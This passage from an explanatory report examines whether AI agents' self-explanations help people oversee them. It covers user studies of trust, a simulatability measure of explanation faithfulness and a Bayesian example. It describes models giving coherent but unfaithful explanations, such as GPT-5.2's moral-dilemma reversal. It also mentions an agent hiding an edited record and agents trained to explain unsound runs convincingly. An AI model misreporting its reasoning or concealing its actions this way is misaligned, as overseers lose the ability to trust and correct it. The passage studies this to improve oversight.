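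The second study compared ways of summarising the agent's work. Participants recognised only 39% of wrong answers when they saw a flowchart of the agent's steps, but 65% when they saw a checklist of what the answer had to satisfy. The comparison is rough because each design came with different tasks. But participants who accepted a wrong answer often explained that the agent's process looked reasonable.

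For the third study, the researchers built an interface that combined the checklist with the agent's assumptions and links to its evidence. Accuracy rose from 72.9% with the old interface to 77.1% with the new one, a difference of two judgments out of 48. The published averages imply that participants accepted 11 of the 24 wrong answers with each interface, so the whole gain came from rejecting two fewer right answers. Their average confidence in the wrong answers they accepted rose from 3.64 to 4.82 on a seven-point scale, though the size of that rise is very uncertain with so few cases. One possible cause is that the new interface showed a green tick whenever the agent's trace indicated that it had met a requirement, even if it hadn't.

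A larger experiment measured the effect of explanations separately for right and wrong answers. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) gave high-school graduates difficult science and mathematics problems, each with a model's answer. Half of the answers were wrong. The participants knew enough to follow an explanation but usually not enough to solve the problem. Each group had 25 people. The last column is calculated from the published scores.

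| What accompanied the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.9% | 53% |
| The reasoning trace | 76.0% | 55% |
| A summary of the trace | 64.6% | 52% |
| An explanation arguing for the answer | 75.0% | 58% |
| Arguments for and against the answer | 67.7% | 47% |

Palod and colleagues conclude that traces and one-sided explanations persuade people without informing them, and that only the two-sided explanation helped. The first claim seems too strong, because traces and one-sided explanations increased acceptance of right answers considerably more than acceptance of wrong ones, and overall accuracy was 60.4% with both the trace and the two-sided explanation. The two-sided explanation is still attractive to anyone worried about errors, since it was the only one that clearly reduced acceptance of wrong answers. Each group had at most 200 judgments,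 so the estimates of all these differences are imprecise.

Other studies are more encouraging. In *LLM4Trust* (2026), explanations raised the accuracy of 20 volunteers by 29% and their confidence by 25% on questions about whether one party should trust another. But if most of the explanations supported right answers, the volunteers could have improved just by agreeing with them. Everyday conditions are also less favourable than those in a study where people are paid to judge carefully. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich cite interviews in which 17 developers said they oversaw agents with spot checks and rules of thumb, and a small study in which engineers became less attentive as a task went on.

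### Explanations that predict behaviour

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) present the strongest evidence in favour of self-explanations in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*. They argue that hint tests find less and less as models become harder to mislead, and propose a test that doesn't depend on tricking the model. It measures whether an explanation helps someone else predict what the model will do in a similar case, as it should if it reveals how the model makes decisions.

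The test works as follows:

1. A model answers a question, such as whether an employee is likely to leave, and explains its answer.
2. The researchers choose a similar case from real data that differs in at most two features, such as the employee's education and time at the company.
3. A second model, the predictor, sees the first answer and guesses how the model will answer the new case.
4. The predictor guesses again after reading the explanation.
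5. The first model answers the new case, which shows whether each guess was right.

The measure, *normalised simulatability gain* (NSG), is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

NSG = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

For GPT-5.2, the predictors were right 72.50% of the time without the explanation and 82.05% with it. The gain is 9.55 points out of a possible 27.50, so NSG is 0.0955 / 0.2750, or 34.7%. The explanations removed about a third of the predictors' errors. An NSG of 1 would mean perfect prediction, and a negative NSG would mean that the explanation made predictions worse.

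Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models on 7,000 pairs of cases about health, business and ethics, with five predictors. Every model scored above zero, from 11.0% for the smallest Qwen 3 model to 36.5% for Gemma 3 4B. Explanations written for the user were more helpful than the raw reasoning traces of the Qwen models, perhaps because the traces were five times as long.

Part of the gain came from correcting a bias in the predictors, which expected the model to change its answer too often. The better predictors, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash, also improved less. They gained only about five points, an NSG of 23% to 24%, compared with 34% for Qwen3-32B. A capable reader should therefore expect useful help, but less than the headline range suggests.

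Any sensible explanation might help a predictor, whoever wrote it. To check this, the researchers replaced each explanation with one from a model that belonged to a different family but had given the same answer.

| Model family | NSG with its own explanations | NSG with another model's explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% |
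| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% |

Models explained themselves better than outsiders did, by 1.7 to 4.3 points. In one case, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both predicted that an employee would leave. GPT-5.2 emphasized that the employee had not been at the company long, while Claude cited low pay, a junior position, age and education. When the employee had more education and had been at the company longer, GPT-5.2 changed its answer. All five predictors anticipated this change from GPT-5.2's explanation, and none did from Claude's.

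Mayne and colleagues take the advantage as evidence of privileged self-knowledge. The advantage is consistent with that, but the table shows that an outsider's explanation produced between 88% and 95% of the gain, so little of the benefit depends on self-knowledge. Even the remainder might not require introspection. A model that tends to give weight to time at the company will also tend to mention it when writing an explanation from scratch, just as two similar people would give similar reasons for a choice that only one of them made.

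The researchers call an explanation *highly misleading* if all five predictors guessed wrong after reading it. Among the ten models for which they list a rate, the share of such explanations ranged from 5.8% for Gemini 3 Flash to 15.1% for the smallest Qwen model. The explanations may not have caused these errors, since the predictors might have been wrong without them too.

One of GPT-5.2's answers illustrates such a failure. In a moral dilemma, a car would kill four men if it drove straight on and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to drive on, and explained that the numbers were equal and that it would follow the principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it chose to swerve. Few readers would have objected to the explanation, which was coherent and fitted the first choice. Moral dilemmas had the lowest average NSG of the seven datasets,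 at 6.0%. Gemma 3 12B scored −30.4% on them, so readers would have done better to ignore its explanations there.

### Is prediction enough?

An explanation can help someone predict a model's behavior without being faithful, because a false reason predicts well as long as it correlates with the true one. For example, Claude 3.5 Haiku's explanation that it carries the 1 would let anyone predict its answers to other easy sums, even though the model reaches them differently.

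Suppose the delivery agent always takes the first road on its list, and the list puts the shortest road first in 95 jobs out of 100. If the agent says that it takes the shortest road, anyone who believes it will predict 95 of the 100 choices correctly. That is accurate enough for a customer who wants to estimate an arrival time. But the explanation would mislead an engineer who wants to change the agent's routes, because correcting the distances in the agent's data would have no effect. It would also mislead an evaluator worried about the other five jobs, in which the agent doesn't take the shortest road.

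Mayne and colleagues' results therefore justify some trust in explanations of ordinary choices, in cases close to those already tested. But these results are averages over yes-or-no classifications, and the models had no evident motive to mislead. An agent carrying out a long plan has many more choices to explain, and an agent that has edited a delivery record may have a reason to hide it. Mayne and colleagues acknowledge that their measure offers no guarantee about the worst case.

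In their July 2026 opinion paper, Herrewijnen and colleagues propose judging self-explanations by *actionability*, meaning whether they help people make better decisions and act on them. They recommend that people treat an explanation as an argument to evaluate rather than a report of what happened inside the model. For example, a model could give a doctor the evidence for and against several diagnoses and leave the decision to the doctor. The results with two-sided explanations offer some support for this idea.

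They also write that nobody can safely act on an unfaithful explanation, so they want actionability to complement faithfulness, not replace it. This is right for claims about the agent but too strict for claims about the world. If the agent points out that the direct road is four kilometres shorter, the depot manager can check this on a map and act on it, whatever led the agent to choose the road. But she can't use a map to predict what the agent will do tomorrow. The advice to "judge the argument" therefore helps her decide whether to accept a plan, but is much less useful for deciding whether to trust the agent that made it.

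### An illustrative calculation

How much a satisfactory explanation should change an evaluator's mind depends on how often agents with bad processes produce one. The figures in this example are invented. Suppose an evaluator believes that 60% of an agent's successful runs came from a sound process. The agent gives a satisfactory explanation in 95% of the sound runs and 85% of the unsound ones. In 1,000 successful runs, this gives:

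| | Satisfactory explanation | Unsatisfactory explanation | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound process | 570 | 30 | 600 |
| Unsound process | 340 | 60 | 400 |
| Total | 910 | 90 | 1,000 |

Of the 910 runs with a satisfactory explanation, 570 were sound, or 62.6%. The explanation has raised the evaluator's estimate by less than three points. Bayes' rule gives the same result in terms of odds:

odds after = odds before × *p*(explanation given sound) / *p*(explanation given unsound)

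The odds before the explanation are 60 to 40, or 1.5. The ratio is 0.95 / 0.85, or about 1.12, so the odds after it are about 1.68, which is again a probability of 62.6%. If the ratio were 1, the explanation would not be evidence.

An unsatisfactory explanation is much more informative here. Only 30 of those 90 runs were sound, so the estimate falls from 60% to 33%. It can therefore make sense to ask for explanations and investigate the bad ones, even if the good ones are weak evidence. Asking the same agent ten times would not provide ten times as much evidence, because an agent that has found a convincing false reason once will probably find it again.

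Suppose instead that the evaluator reorders the list of roads, and 95% of sound agents but only 20% of unsound ones pass this test. A pass raises the estimated probability that the agent is sound from 60% to 88%, even if the agent gives no explanation.

The experiment with the science and mathematics problems gives a real ratio for comparison, although it concerns right answers rather than sound processes. Readers of one-sided explanations accepted 75% of right answers and 58% of wrong ones, a ratio of about 1.3. Half of the answers were right, so a reader's acceptance raised the probability that an answer was right from 50% to 56.2%. Acceptance by readers who saw no explanation raised it to 53.3%.

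The ratio can also get worse over time. If a developer rewards an agent for explanations that satisfy readers, whether or not they are true, the agent may learn to explain unsound runs as convincingly as sound ones. If both rates in the example reached 95%, a satisfactory explanation would leave the evaluator's estimate at 60%.
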